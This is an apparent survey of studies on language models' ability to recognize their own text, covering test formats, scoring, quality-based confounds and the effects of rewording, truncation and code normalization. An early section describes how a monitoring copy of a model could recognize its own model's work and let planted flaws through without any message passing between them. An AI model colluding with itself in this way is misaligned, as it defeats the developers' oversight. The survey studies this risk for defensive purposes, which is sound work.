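# How well language models recognize their own outputs after paraphrase, editing and format changes

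## What self-recognition means and how it is tested

Self-recognition is a language model's ability to tell its own outputs from those of people or other models. Researchers have tested for it since 2023, using news summaries, essays, computer code and transcripts of models working as agents. Developers now use models as judges, which compare or grade other models' outputs, and as monitors, which check those outputs for errors or sabotage. Self-recognition matters in these roles because, for example, a judge that recognizes its own work may favor it.

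Self-recognition could also make monitoring less reliable. If one copy of a model writes code and a second copy checks it for planted flaws, the second could recognize the first's work and let a flaw through without the two exchanging a message. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of collusion among the risks. A developer could reword everything before the monitor reads it, but that helps only if recognition depends on the wording and doesn't survive ordinary rewording.

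### What counts as recognizing oneself

The usual definition comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. They use "self" to mean only that the same underlying model writes a summary and later reads it, under different prompts. The model doesn't need to have any idea of itself. The definition also separates recognition from self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own output. A model could prefer its own summaries for their style without being able to identify them as its own.

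Self-recognition is a different task from detecting AI-written text. A detector separates machine text from human text. It can be any outside program, and many detectors measure how predictable a text is to some language model. In a self-recognition test, the model gets only the text and a question. The choice of comparison text matters because a model that picks its own summary over a journalist's may have detected only that one of them was machine-written. To show that it recognizes itself, it must also distinguish its own text from that of other models.

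A model can learn its own name in training without learning enough about how it writes to recognize its own text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models "Who are you?" ten times each. Nine named their own family, such as GPT or Claude, every time. The tenth, GLM-4.5, wrongly called itself Claude in half of its answers. When the same models had to say which of the ten had written a given text, they were right 10 to 11% of the time, about what guessing would give.

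Recognizing that one wrote an answer is also different from judging whether it is correct. Researchers call a model calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model might be rightly sure that a program works without any indication of who wrote it.

"Self" can also refer to an instance, a model or a model family. An instance is one running copy with its own conversation. The model is the set of trained numbers, or weights, that any number of instances share. The family includes earlier versions, fine-tuned variants and successors. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) showed that a model's answers about itself can depend heavily on which meaning it is trained to use. They told five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) about a deployment running elsewhere with the same weights and context, and asked each model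 whether that deployment was itself. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. This rose to 70% after they trained the models on statements that "I" refers to the weights, and fell to zero after training on statements that "I" refers to the running process.

A model that takes "you" to mean the present process could truthfully deny writing a text that its weights produced yesterday. St. Amand and colleagues guard against this in their pairwise test by telling the model that it wrote one of the texts in another conversation. The five earlier studies they review all use "self" to mean the same model, regardless of which instance wrote the text. Related models complicate any test, because it isn't clear whether a Claude model is right or wrong to accept another Claude model's message as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this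 in one experiment by leaving other Claude models' messages out of the comparison set whenever they tested a Claude model.

### The questions

In a pairwise test, the model is shown two texts, one of which is its own. Panickssery and colleagues gave the model an article and two summaries and asked, "Can you tell me which summary you wrote?" The model had to reply "1" or "2", so chance accuracy is 50%. Models often favor one position regardless of which text is there. When the order of the summaries changed, Llama 2 switched to the other summary on 89% of pairs and GPT-4 on 25%. Experimenters therefore usually run each pair twice, once in each order.

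An individual test presents a single text. St. Amand and colleagues told the model that half the texts in the pool were its own, then asked, "Is this response your original output?" This format is harder because the model has nothing to compare the text with. It also more closely resembles how a monitor works when it reads one piece of work at a time.

The third format gives the model a list of candidate authors. Bai and colleagues asked, "Which of these models most likely generated this text?" and listed ten names, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The model needs to know something about how the other nine write, and its beliefs about the names can interfere with its answer. In one written explanation, GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5" because it believed no such model had been released yet.

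Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) used a variant of the list in *Style, Not Self*. They showed a model two programs, named the two authors, and asked which program one of them had written. Their first prompt accidentally revealed the answer by listing the names in the same order as the programs, and eight of the ten runs with that prompt scored between 86 and 99% as a result. They threw the runs out and randomized the two orders separately.

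### Next-token probabilities and chat roles

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it picks one. The reply "1" in a pairwise test is such a token. A researcher who can see the probabilities learns how confident the model is as well as which option it chose. For example, a model that gives "1" a probability of 0.95 is much more confident than one that gives it 0.51, though both reply "1". Panickssery and colleagues scored their models by the relative probability of the two options, averaged over both orders.

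Self-recognition can also be measured from the model's token probabilities, without asking the model anything. Their entropy, $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$, is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one token and rises as it spreads out. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, computed entropy while models read various texts and found that it was lower when a model read its own text. This is implicit recognition, and it does not show whether the model can say whose text it is reading.

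Chat models receive a conversation as one long text in which each message has a role label showing its supposed author. The system role is for standing instructions, the user role for the person's messages, and the assistant role for the model's replies. But anyone who controls the input can put text the model didn't write under the assistant label. Such text is called a prefill. Wang and colleagues inserted prefills and then asked the model whether any of its earlier messages had been inserted, allowing only the answers "me" and "not me".

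Most recognition tests paste the candidate texts into a user message. St. Amand and colleagues tested candidates both in a user message and as apparent earlier replies of the model. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the role by moving an identical message between the assistant, user and system roles. If a model attributes the message to itself only in the assistant role, it is using the role label rather than recognizing its own style, since the message need not have come from the model at all. Researchers describe both as a model recognizing its own messages, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

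### Scoring the answers

Yes/no answers invite a particular mistake. Some models say yes to nearly every text and some say no to nearly every text, whoever wrote it. This is response bias, and it can pass for skill or for the lack of it. The remedy is balanced accuracy:

$$BA = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,P(\text{yes} \mid \text{own}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{other})\,]$$

Balanced accuracy (BA) is the average of two rates: the share of its own texts that a model identifies as its own, and the share of other authors' texts that it rejects. If a model answers yes at the same rate $q$ regardless of the author, then $BA = \tfrac{1}{2}[q + (1 - q)]$, which is 50% for every $q$, so answering yes more or less often does not by itself raise the score.

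In Barkhordar and Thapa's individual test, one third of the texts are the model's own. With 300 texts in that proportion, a model that always answers "no" is right about the 200 it didn't write, so its raw accuracy is 66.7%, but its balanced accuracy is ½(0 + 1), or 50%. A model that answers "yes" to 90 of its own 100 texts and to 140 of the other 200 is right about 90 + 60 texts. Its raw accuracy is 50%, but its balanced accuracy is ½(0.9 + 0.3), or 60%. Raw accuracy ranks the second model below the first, even though the second has some ability to tell the texts apart and the first has shown none.

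GPT-5 never answered "yes" in Barkhordar and Thapa's 1,668 trials, yet its raw accuracy was between 61 and 66%. Always answering "no" would have scored 66.7%, but GPT-5 fell short of that because refusals counted as errors. The fewer of the texts are the model's own, the higher a constant "no" scores. In Bai and colleagues' yes/no test, only one text in ten was the model's own, so it would have scored 90%.

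A pairwise score far below 50% means that the model can tell the two texts apart but usually identifies the wrong one as its own.

### Changing the text

To learn which features recognition depends on, experimenters alter the text and repeat the test. Truncating a text removes some of every kind of evidence at once. A related method is to make two texts the same length, as Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) did in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, so that the model cannot use length as a clue.

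Synonym replacement swaps a few words for others with the same meaning. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) changed only two words in each answer. A model outside the experiment proposed the swaps, and it could not replace filler words or words that appeared in the question.

Paraphrase rewrites the whole text and keeps the meaning. The choice of paraphraser matters because a paraphraser tends to leave its own style in the text. Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer so that both answers would sound like the judge. This removes the difference in style between the two answers but doesn't disguise the judge's own style. Having a third party paraphrase the judge's answer would be a different experiment, although both are called paraphrase.

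Style transfer deliberately changes the style of a text, for instance from formal to casual. Mahbub and Feng did this with code. They rewrote code that spells out each step as code that describes the result, and kept only the rewrites that behaved like the originals on the test cases.

Code normalization rewrites a program by fixed rules, without a language model, so it doesn't add a new author's habits to the code. Barkhordar and Thapa's version deletes comments, type annotations and docstrings (the descriptions at the head of a function), renames local variables to v0, v1 and so on, and regenerates the program from its parsed structure to standardize the layout. In one GPT-5 function, which checks whether a set of sequences all have the same length, normalization removed the description and renamed the variable `target_len` to `v3`, but kept every step of the method.

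A change of chat role, finally, alters no word of the text. It changes only the label above it.

### Two controls

If recognition drops after one of these changes, the change may simply have made the text worse. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) reported in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* that models tend to pick whichever text looks best as their own, whoever wrote it, so they may fail to pick a damaged text for reasons unrelated to authorship. Experimenters therefore have to check quality separately. Mahbub and Feng had human raters compare 500 answers before and after the synonym swaps, and the raters found them equivalent. They also measured how much the same swaps affected judges that had written neither answer, and found that the effect was much stronger when the altered answer was the judge's own. Code allows a more decisive check than prose does, because it can be run.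 In Barkhordar and Thapa's experiment, normalized programs passed and failed exactly the same tasks as the originals.

The other control is a comparison with rules that involve no language model. Barkhordar and Thapa ran seven such rules, based on length, comments, docstrings and type annotations, against every pairwise result. GPT-5 picked its own code over that of Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, on 81.9% of pairs. But GPT-5's programs averaged 18 lines and Grok's 7, and the rule "choose the longer one" scored 97.5% on the same pairs. When such a simple rule does better than the model, the model's success is weak evidence of self-recognition.

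A score at chance after a change may mean that the change removed the signs of authorship from the text. It may also mean that the signs remain but the model does not use them when asked, or that the model registers them internally but its answer does not reflect them. To separate the first possibility from the others, Barkhordar and Thapa trained a small classifier on the same programs, before and after normalization, to see how much authorship information the code still carried. They also excluded pairs of programs that normalization had made identical, up to a third of the total for some pairs of models, because no method could tell those apart.

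## How well models recognize their own unaltered prose

Measuring how much rewording reduces self-recognition requires a baseline score on unaltered text, and published baselines vary widely. In 2024 GPT-4 picked out its own news summaries 73.5% of the time. In 2025 ten newer models did no better than guessing when they had to identify which of them had written a text. By late 2026 the strongest models could name the company behind almost any text from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Much of the disagreement arises because the experimenters asked different questions. Much of the rest arises because many models tend to pick whichever text looks better as their own.

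### The first measurements

Panickssery and colleagues took 2,000 articles from two news collections, each with a human-written summary, and had three models write their own summaries. They standardized the punctuation and opening capitals so that the models could not identify the human summaries by their formatting. All three models scored above 50% in the pairwise test, and GPT-4 averaged 73.5% against the other two models and the human summaries. All three found the human summaries easiest to tell from their own, so GPT-4's average against the other two models alone was lower.

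The errors did not suggest that the models recognized their own style. Weaker models had trouble telling their summaries from those of stronger models. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from human ones but not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 struggled to distinguish its own from GPT-4's. GPT-4 was also no better at rejecting Llama 2's summaries than GPT-3.5's, although only GPT-3.5 comes from the same company as GPT-4.

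In the individual test, Llama 2 gave "yes, I wrote this" an average probability between 0.715 and 0.730 regardless of who had written the summary. GPT-3.5 was nearly as indiscriminate, averaging 0.878 for its own summaries, 0.885 for GPT-4's and 0.769 for human ones. GPT-4 gave much lower probabilities. Panickssery and colleagues single it out as the only discerning model in this format, and its answers did vary with the author, averaging 0.039 for its own summaries, 0.030 for GPT-3.5's and 0.013 for human ones. But its average for Llama 2's summaries was 0.195, five times as high as for its own.

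Taste could explain some of the pairwise result. Twenty human annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. A judge who shared their taste and always picked the summary it preferred would therefore have scored above chance at identifying GPT-4's summaries and below chance at identifying Llama 2's, even if it knew nothing about authorship.

Laine and colleagues also ran pairwise tests in 2024, but they compared models' own text only with human-written text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their results as mixed, with some models clearly above chance. Human text is the easiest for a model to distinguish from its own, so those scores are weak evidence of how well a model would distinguish its own text from another model's.

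### Claiming the better text

Davidson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Panickssery's group in the same year. They modeled their test on the security questions that banks ask callers. Ten models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, each wrote 500 questions meant to elicit answers that the model could later distinguish from other models' answers. Some questions asked the model to invent a being with three unusual powers, and others asked how many times the letter "e" occurs in a sentence. All ten models then answered a sample of the questions without being told their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or a company, then asked each model to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

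To put the three versions on one scale, they assumed that a model gives every answer a noisy score and picks the highest. Rivals' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score of the model's own answer follows the same distribution shifted up by $X$. With two answers on offer, this works out at

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{X}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

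where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $X$ is 0, the model is guessing. If $X$ is 1, it is right 76% of the time with two answers and about 49% of the time with five, where chance is 20%. For many of the models, all three versions gave similar results once converted in this way, so the number of options was not what separated good scores from bad ones.

Some models scored above chance throughout, but this alone doesn't show self-recognition, because others scored well below chance. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time. GPT-3.5 could evidently tell the two answers apart but claimed the wrong one. The ten models also roughly agreed on whose answers to claim, and the resulting order resembled public rankings of model ability, except for GPT-4. The pattern stayed much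 the same when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written. This is the quality heuristic, in which a model claims the text that looks better, whoever wrote it.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from training. Developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly, so the model may treat any highly rated answer as the sort of thing it would write. If different companies' human raters have similar tastes, their models will treat the same answers this way. This is a conjecture, but it fits the finding that the shared order became much weaker when the two answers responded to unrelated questions and were harder to compare for quality.

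Some successes came from recognizable habits. Llama 3 70B tends to open with a compliment or enthusiasm, and Claude 3 Opus often begins by partly declining the request. In the version with a 100-word limit, Claude 3 Opus identified its own answers 62% of the time when they had neither feature, 82% when they opened with a compliment or enthusiasm, and 75% when they contained a refusal. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 67%, 80% and 88%. Both models stayed above chance without these cues, but they were also among the stronger models in the panel, which the quality heuristic helps.

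St. Amand and colleagues tested the heuristic on a larger scale, with up to 21 models and 250 prompts. The prompts asked for summaries of how-to articles, replies to everyday chat requests, answers to sensitive questions, and code. They measured quality by each model's Elo rating from Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models. If one model leads another by 100 points, voters are expected to prefer it about 64% of the time. In every format, a model was more accurate the higher its rating was relative to the other model's. After adjusting for differences between models and task domains, they found that the rating gap accounted for 23 to 34% of the variance in accuracy. When a user message contained two texts, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for each 100 points of rating difference.

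They also repeated the tests, asking about quality instead of authorship. Across models, how often a model picked its own text as better closely tracked how often it picked that text as its own, with an $R^2$ between 0.61 and 0.89 in the pairwise tests, depending on the domain. For code, Barkhordar and Thapa found that authorship claims were tied to visible features, with four of their five models claiming the longer and better documented program.

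This close correlation doesn't show whether models claim the texts they already prefer or prefer texts because they recognize them as their own. Panickssery and colleagues found some evidence for the second. They labeled each summary with its author and asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 which was better. On one of the two news collections, swapping the labels reversed the models' preference, so that they favored whichever summary carried their own name. On the other collection, and with Llama 2, the swap made no clear difference. A belief about authorship can therefore sometimes change a preference, but it cannot explain the models that score below chance. A weak model that recognized its own text, and preferred it for that reason, would not keep choosing a stronger rival's text as its own, so in those models the preference must come first.

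### One text or two

St. Amand and colleagues varied both the format and the rival, so their results are the best guide to why earlier studies disagreed. Pairwise tests gave higher median accuracy than individual tests, and a much wider spread. They suggest that the median rises because a model that sees both texts has about twice as much material and can look for differences between them. They think the spread widens because a direct comparison gives models more information for applying the quality heuristic, which raises the scores of strong models and lowers those of weak ones.

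When a user message contained two texts, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 80% or more in all four domains, and Qwen 3.0 80B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, reached about 95% on summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below chance in several domains. When models were given one text at a time, most scored close to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to eighth, and Qwen 3.0 80B dropped from third to twelfth. Claude Opus 4.1 still scored high in three domains, and GPT-4.1 did well in all four.

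A model can also recognize its own prose by comparing it with altered text in the same document, rather than with a second text. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the one part of each of their own stories that a model had modified. Across 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance, but it depended heavily on which model wrote the story and which modified it.

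Recognition also depends on where the text appears in the conversation. St. Amand and colleagues presented the candidates as the model's earlier replies and told it that one of them had been, or might have been, replaced. Median accuracy was lower than when the candidates appeared in a user message. This may be surprising, since in ordinary use a model's own writing appears only in the assistant's turns. When a single text was presented as an earlier reply, models hardly recognized their own writing.

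Bai and colleagues concluded from yes/no tests that models consistently fail to recognize themselves. Each of their ten models wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words, in response to 20 prompts for stories, explanations and opinion pieces. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts in each collection, one at a time. Mean accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, while always answering "no" would have scored 90%. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed a text as their own, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of them. GPT-5 explained in one case that it leaned towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea. A model that follows this policy when unsure would give the same answers whether it had some ability to recognize its own writing or none.

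The 90% baseline is also hard to beat. Suppose a model labels as its own 40% of the 100 texts it wrote and 15% of the other 900. It is right 805 times out of 1,000, well below the baseline, but its balanced accuracy is 62.5%. Bai and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of texts labeled as the model's own that really are with the share of its own texts that it labels correctly. Every model they tested scored under 30%, and the hypothetical model would score 29%. Their yes/no test therefore rules out strong recognition, but it is consistent with about as much recognition as the better models showed in St. Amand and colleagues' individual tests.

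### Against an equal rival

If models did nothing except claim the better text, then a model facing an equally good rival should score about 50%. St. Amand and colleagues estimated that score by fitting straight lines to their data,

$$y = \beta x + \alpha_g,$$

where $y$ is accuracy, $x$ is the model's rating minus its rival's, and $\alpha_g$ is a separate starting level for each combination of model and task domain. The slope $\beta$ is the same for all of them. Setting $x$ to zero gives the accuracy that the line predicts against a rival with the same rating. With two texts in a user message, it was above 50% for 21 of 23 model configurations (a model counts twice if it ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning), and for 17 of them the whole 95% interval was above 50%.

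The table shows these predicted accuracies (in percent) for several of the models without step-by-step reasoning, and the average over all configurations. The assistant-turn columns are based on 12 configurations.

| Model | Two texts, user message | One text, user message | Two texts, assistant turns | One text, assistant turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4 | 51.4 | 71.9 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2 | 61.5 | 79.2 | 54.4 |
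| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.2 | 52.6 | 69.1 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 60.1 | 52.4 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0 | 45.9 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Average | 59.9 | 54.0 | 59.8 | 51.6 |

The average of 59.9% is a modest advantage. Given the slope of 15 percentage points per 100 rating points, a rival rated about 66 points higher would eliminate it. Models also differ in ways the averages hide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is barely above chance with two texts in a user message but reaches 69.1% when the same comparison takes place in its own turns, whereas GPT-4.1 does best with a single text in a user message. Testing only GPT-4.1 would have led to different conclusions about formats than testing only Qwen.

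Two models with the same Arena rating may still differ a good deal at summarizing an article, because Arena voters judge general conversation. St. Amand and colleagues tried a stricter comparison, using only models rated within 20 points of each other. In the pairwise tests, the correlation between a model's rating and its accuracy fell from 0.58–0.80 to 0.03–0.27, as one would expect if quality had been driving it. Some models, including Qwen 3.0 80B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still scored well. But few pairs were left, and a larger share of them had two models from the same developer, so the researchers treat these results as only suggestive.

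A harder problem is that training shapes both what a model writes and what it considers good writing, so a model could rate its own summaries higher than Arena voters do without recognizing them. It would then choose them over summaries from an equally rated model. The pairwise column can't rule this out. Tests with single texts are somewhat better evidence because claimed authorship was less closely tied to judged quality, with an $R^2$ as low as 0.04 in one domain, although scores so close to 50% would weaken any correlation. The strongest evidence for recognition in prose is therefore the 60 to 62% that Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1 score with one text in a user message. Most of the other models tested prefer better text and have, at most, a slight ability to recognize their own.

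### Naming the author

Results on naming the author changed the most between 2025 and 2026. The ten models that Bai and colleagues tested were right no more often than chance (10.3 to 10.9% of the time), but their guesses heavily favored GPT and Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts and received 94.0% of the guesses for the shorter texts and 97.7% for the longer ones. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so it was right about all of its own texts and wrong about all the others. In St. Amand and colleagues' individual tests, where the model is told in the prompt that half of the texts are its own, GPT-4.1 distinguishes its own texts from others' about 60% of the time.

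The models' written reasoning suggests that their guesses came from the same quality heuristic. They ranked GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as the top tier and credited good writing to those families. In one case, however, GPT-5 cited a specific habit of style, the phrase "not merely X but Y", and attributed it to Claude. Gemini had written the text, and it also used "not merely" more often than any other model.

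Results were better on a narrower task. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), a Claude model without special training attributed political analyses to the models that wrote them with an F1 of 70.4%, averaged over the candidates, compared with 20% for chance. It correctly identified 79.1% of its own texts, 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's. The higher figure for its own texts is weak evidence of self-recognition, because a model that answers "Claude" too often would also produce it. That bias would not as easily explain the overall score, but a Llama model scored only about 24% on the same task.

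Some of the newest models do far better still. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 companies, and asked five recent models who had written each text, without giving them a list of names. On texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 97.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 58.8% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 28.7%, and both mostly answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic", much as the 2025 models had.

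Better models are probably only part of the explanation. Desai and colleagues had each model list its observations, with quotations, before answering, while St. Amand and colleagues allowed only a single digit. In a related test of whether a person or a machine had written a text, Desai's group found that asking for observations before the answer raised accuracy. The observations also show that models can rely heavily on small punctuation habits. The models associated curly quotation marks and a missing serial comma with GPT, spaces around dashes with Claude, and a mixture of straight and curly quotation marks with Gemini.

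A model that can name the company behind a text may still be unable to tell whether it wrote the text itself. Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, but for 64% of the texts by three models released before mid-2025. Desai and colleagues found that success depended on how long a model had been public, presumably because training data contains more writing by older models. A new model's own output can't be in the web text it trained on before its release, so it can't learn to recognize itself this way, though it can learn how its predecessors write. That knowledge also leads to errors on text by imitators. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two models from Chinese companies.

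## Shortened texts and small word changes

Experiments on length and synonyms only partly support the idea that a model recognizes its writing by small habits spread through a text. If it did, it should do better with more text, and changing two words should make little difference. Llama 3 8B could hardly tell its own texts from other models' when all the texts were the same length. Ten newer models scored lower on 500-word texts than on 100-word ones. Several judges identified their own answers less often after another model replaced two words with synonyms, though the drop was only one to three percentage points for the four judges with exact figures.

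### Equal lengths

The experiments on Llama 3 8B come from *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, which Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery posted in 2024 and published in 2025. (Arjun Panickssery led the earlier study of news summaries.) They compared the base version of the model, which has only learned to continue text, with the chat version, which was trained further to answer as an assistant and was probably exposed to many of its own answers during that training.

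The texts came from four sources. Two were collections of news articles with human summaries. The CNN summaries were three or four short sentences long, and the BBC summaries were one sentence. The third was a set of summarizing and fact-finding tasks about Wikipedia articles, with human answers. For the fourth, the model had to continue the openings of longer texts, including Reddit posts and the EU AI Act. The Wikipedia set had 1,188 texts and each of the others 1,000. In the main tests, the model saw the source text and the writer's instructions along with the summary or continuation.

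When the texts kept their original lengths, the chat model did better than chance at picking its own text over a human's in all four sets. It also beat chance against other models in every set except the continuations. But Ackerman and Panickssery found that its texts were typically 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as the human ones in three of the sets, and that it used length as a cue. The longer its own text was relative to the other, the higher the probability it gave to having written it. In the Wikipedia set, its answers were typically only 0.71 times as long as the human ones, yet it still leaned towards the longer text. The correlation between relative length and claimed authorship in comparisons with human texts was 0.41 in that set, higher than in any other, so the model relied on length most in the set where length was misleading.

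They removed the length cue either by keeping only texts that happened to have the same length or by cutting all texts to the same number of characters. They cut the model's own texts too, so that an abrupt ending would not reveal the author. Both methods had similar effects. Since the first leaves every text whole, this suggests that the missing length cue mattered more than the missing words. The chat model lost all or most of its ability to distinguish its own texts from those of other models, except the base version, which sometimes writes gibberish. It could still distinguish its own texts from human ones, though usually less well than before. In the Wikipedia set it improved, presumably because length was no longer a misleading cue.

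Length can be a legitimate cue, since a tendency to write at length is part of a model's style. The base version also used length, but it treated longer texts as someone else's, even though its own summaries were longer than the others. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat version may have learned in training that it tends to write more. But a model that rated longer answers as better, and picked the better answer as its own, would behave the same way. The Wikipedia results fit either explanation.

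The individual test gives the clearest comparison between the two versions. The score is the share of cases in which the model gave "yes, I wrote this" a higher probability for its own text than for the human one. A general tendency to say yes therefore does not affect the score, and chance is 50%. The last column comes from a separate run in which the chat model received the text without the source or the instructions. That run also included a fifth set, answers to Quora questions.

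| Texts | Chat model (%) | Base model (%) | Chat model, text alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN summaries | 57.2 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| BBC summaries | 61.0 | 50.3 | 40.6 |
| Wikipedia tasks | 52.3 | 49.5 | 52.2 |
| Continuations | 65.8 | 48.5 | 65.6 |
| Quora answers | not reported | not reported | 62.3 |

The chat model's scores on the Wikipedia tasks and on CNN summaries shown alone are too close to 50% to count as recognition. The base model is at chance throughout. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that a model needs experience of its own output to recognize it. But base models are also bad at answering questions in general, which may partly explain the failure. The base model's internal activity does differ between its own texts and human ones, even though its answers don't.

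The last column is the most relevant to shortened texts. The summaries were under 100 tokens and the continuations about 400. Without the source article, the chat model could not identify its own summaries. On the BBC summaries, each a sentence of 20 to 30 words, it scored significantly below chance, meaning it favored the human's sentence over its own more often than not. When given the article, it reached 61.0%, perhaps because it could consider which facts it would have picked. The missing context made no difference for the continuations.

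That looks like an effect of length, but a summary also leaves its writer less freedom than a continuation does. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify which of eight models had written a response. On one set of prompts, accuracy was 85% for explanations, 88% for creative writing and 95% for arguments and advice, but only 36% for rewriting a given text and 39% for combining given sources. Chance was 12.5%. If summaries likewise carry fewer signs of their author, length alone can't explain the model's failure on them.

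### More text, more yes answers

Longer texts should be easier to recognize, for statistical reasons. If every word carries a little independent evidence about the author, the total evidence grows in proportion to the number of words, while the random variation around it grows only with the square root of that number. A reader who picks the right text out of two 60% of the time from 100 words would then be right about 71% of the time from 500. Real words aren't independent, so the gain would be smaller, but there should be some.

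Bai and colleagues expected longer texts to help for similar reasons, yet mean yes/no accuracy fell from 82.1% on the short texts to 72.3% on the long ones. This doesn't show that the models became worse at recognizing their writing. Only a tenth of the texts were the model's own, so for a model that says yes at a rate $q$ regardless of the author,

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.1\,q + 0.9\,(1-q) = 0.9 - 0.8\,q.$$

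If none of the ten models could recognize itself, a rise in their average rate of "yes" answers from about 10% to 22% would have produced exactly the two reported mean accuracies. The fall in accuracy is what we would expect if the models said "yes" more often but recognized themselves no better.

Much of the change comes from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which mostly answered no to the short texts and yes to the long ones. The lowest accuracy on the long texts, 11.4%, must be Gemini's, because a model can only score that low by answering yes to at least 79% of them, and no other model mostly answered yes. No model scored above 90% on the short texts, so Gemini's shift could account for up to 7.9 points of the 9.8-point fall in mean accuracy.

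Bai and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that Gemini wrote noticeably more about the long texts than the short ones, analyzing their vocabulary, structure and tone in more detail. The extra analysis evidently gave Gemini more reasons to claim it had written a text, but did not make those claims more accurate. The researchers conclude that extra length tends to reinforce whatever a model already believes. Similarly, when models had to name the author from a list, their bias towards GPT and Claude was slightly stronger on the long texts. A longer text gives a model more evidence of the good writing it credits to those families, so it becomes more confident in naming them, even though good writing is an unreliable sign of who wrote the text.

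The comparison is also weak because the models wrote the 500-word texts separately rather than extending the 100-word ones. No published self-recognition study seems to have cut the same texts to a series of lengths and tested whether the model that wrote them recognized each version. It is therefore unknown how many words a model needs to recognize its own writing, or whether its accuracy rises smoothly with length.

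Modarres and colleagues ran that kind of test with an outside classifier, after having another model reword every response and then removing capitals, punctuation and formatting. The classifier named the right model about 22% of the time from 50 words at the beginning or middle of a response, about 27% from the last 50 words, and about 50% from the full response. Accuracy was higher on responses that had not been reworded, and it also rose with length. So even short, heavily altered passages carry some information about which model wrote them, and endings carry more than beginnings or middles.

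A model's own token probabilities may reveal its authorship from even less text. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes a statistical test that measures how improbable a text is under a model and compares that with the value expected if the model had written it. In experiments separating a model's own text from human text, performance typically leveled off after 20 to 30 tokens for news and stories and after 50 to 100 for factual passages, where people and models write more alike. A single sentence can therefore be enough for this test, though it reads the probabilities directly rather than asking the model whether it wrote the text.

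### Two words changed

Mahbub and Feng wanted to know whether a judge that recognizes its own answer less often also favors it less often. They used 2,086 multiple-choice questions with known right answers, so that they could tell when a judge was wrong to prefer its own answer. The questions were about stories and magazine articles averaging about 4,200 words. Each model chose one of four options and gave a short reason. A judge then received the passage, the question and two such answers, one of them its own, and had to say which was correct.

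The five main judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each saw every pair in both orders, and Mahbub and Feng discarded verdicts that changed with the order. They also discarded pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. They focused on harmful self-preference, in which a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a competitor's right one. The three larger models were the most prone to it. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer in 73% of its comparisons with other models, but its answer was better in only 66% according to the answer key.

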